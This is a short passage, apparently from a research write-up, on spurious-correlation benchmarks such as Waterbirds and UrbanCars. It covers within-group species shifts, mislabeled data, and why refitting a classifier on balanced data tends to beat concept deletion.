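Bird species also vary within each Waterbirds group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group without changing the backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most of the methods tested. A group label records only the class and the background, so balancing by group does not protect a rare species within a group. Some of the dataset's class labels are also wrong, and the paper repeats part of its comparison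 with corrected labels.

In these benchmarks, when people can name the cue and label a few hundred images, refitting a classifier on balanced data is more dependable than deleting a concept, and usually more accurate. The benchmarks provide much less evidence about cues that nobody has named, or about several cues together. With several cues, the UrbanCars results suggest that removing concepts can be worse than leaving the classifier unchanged.
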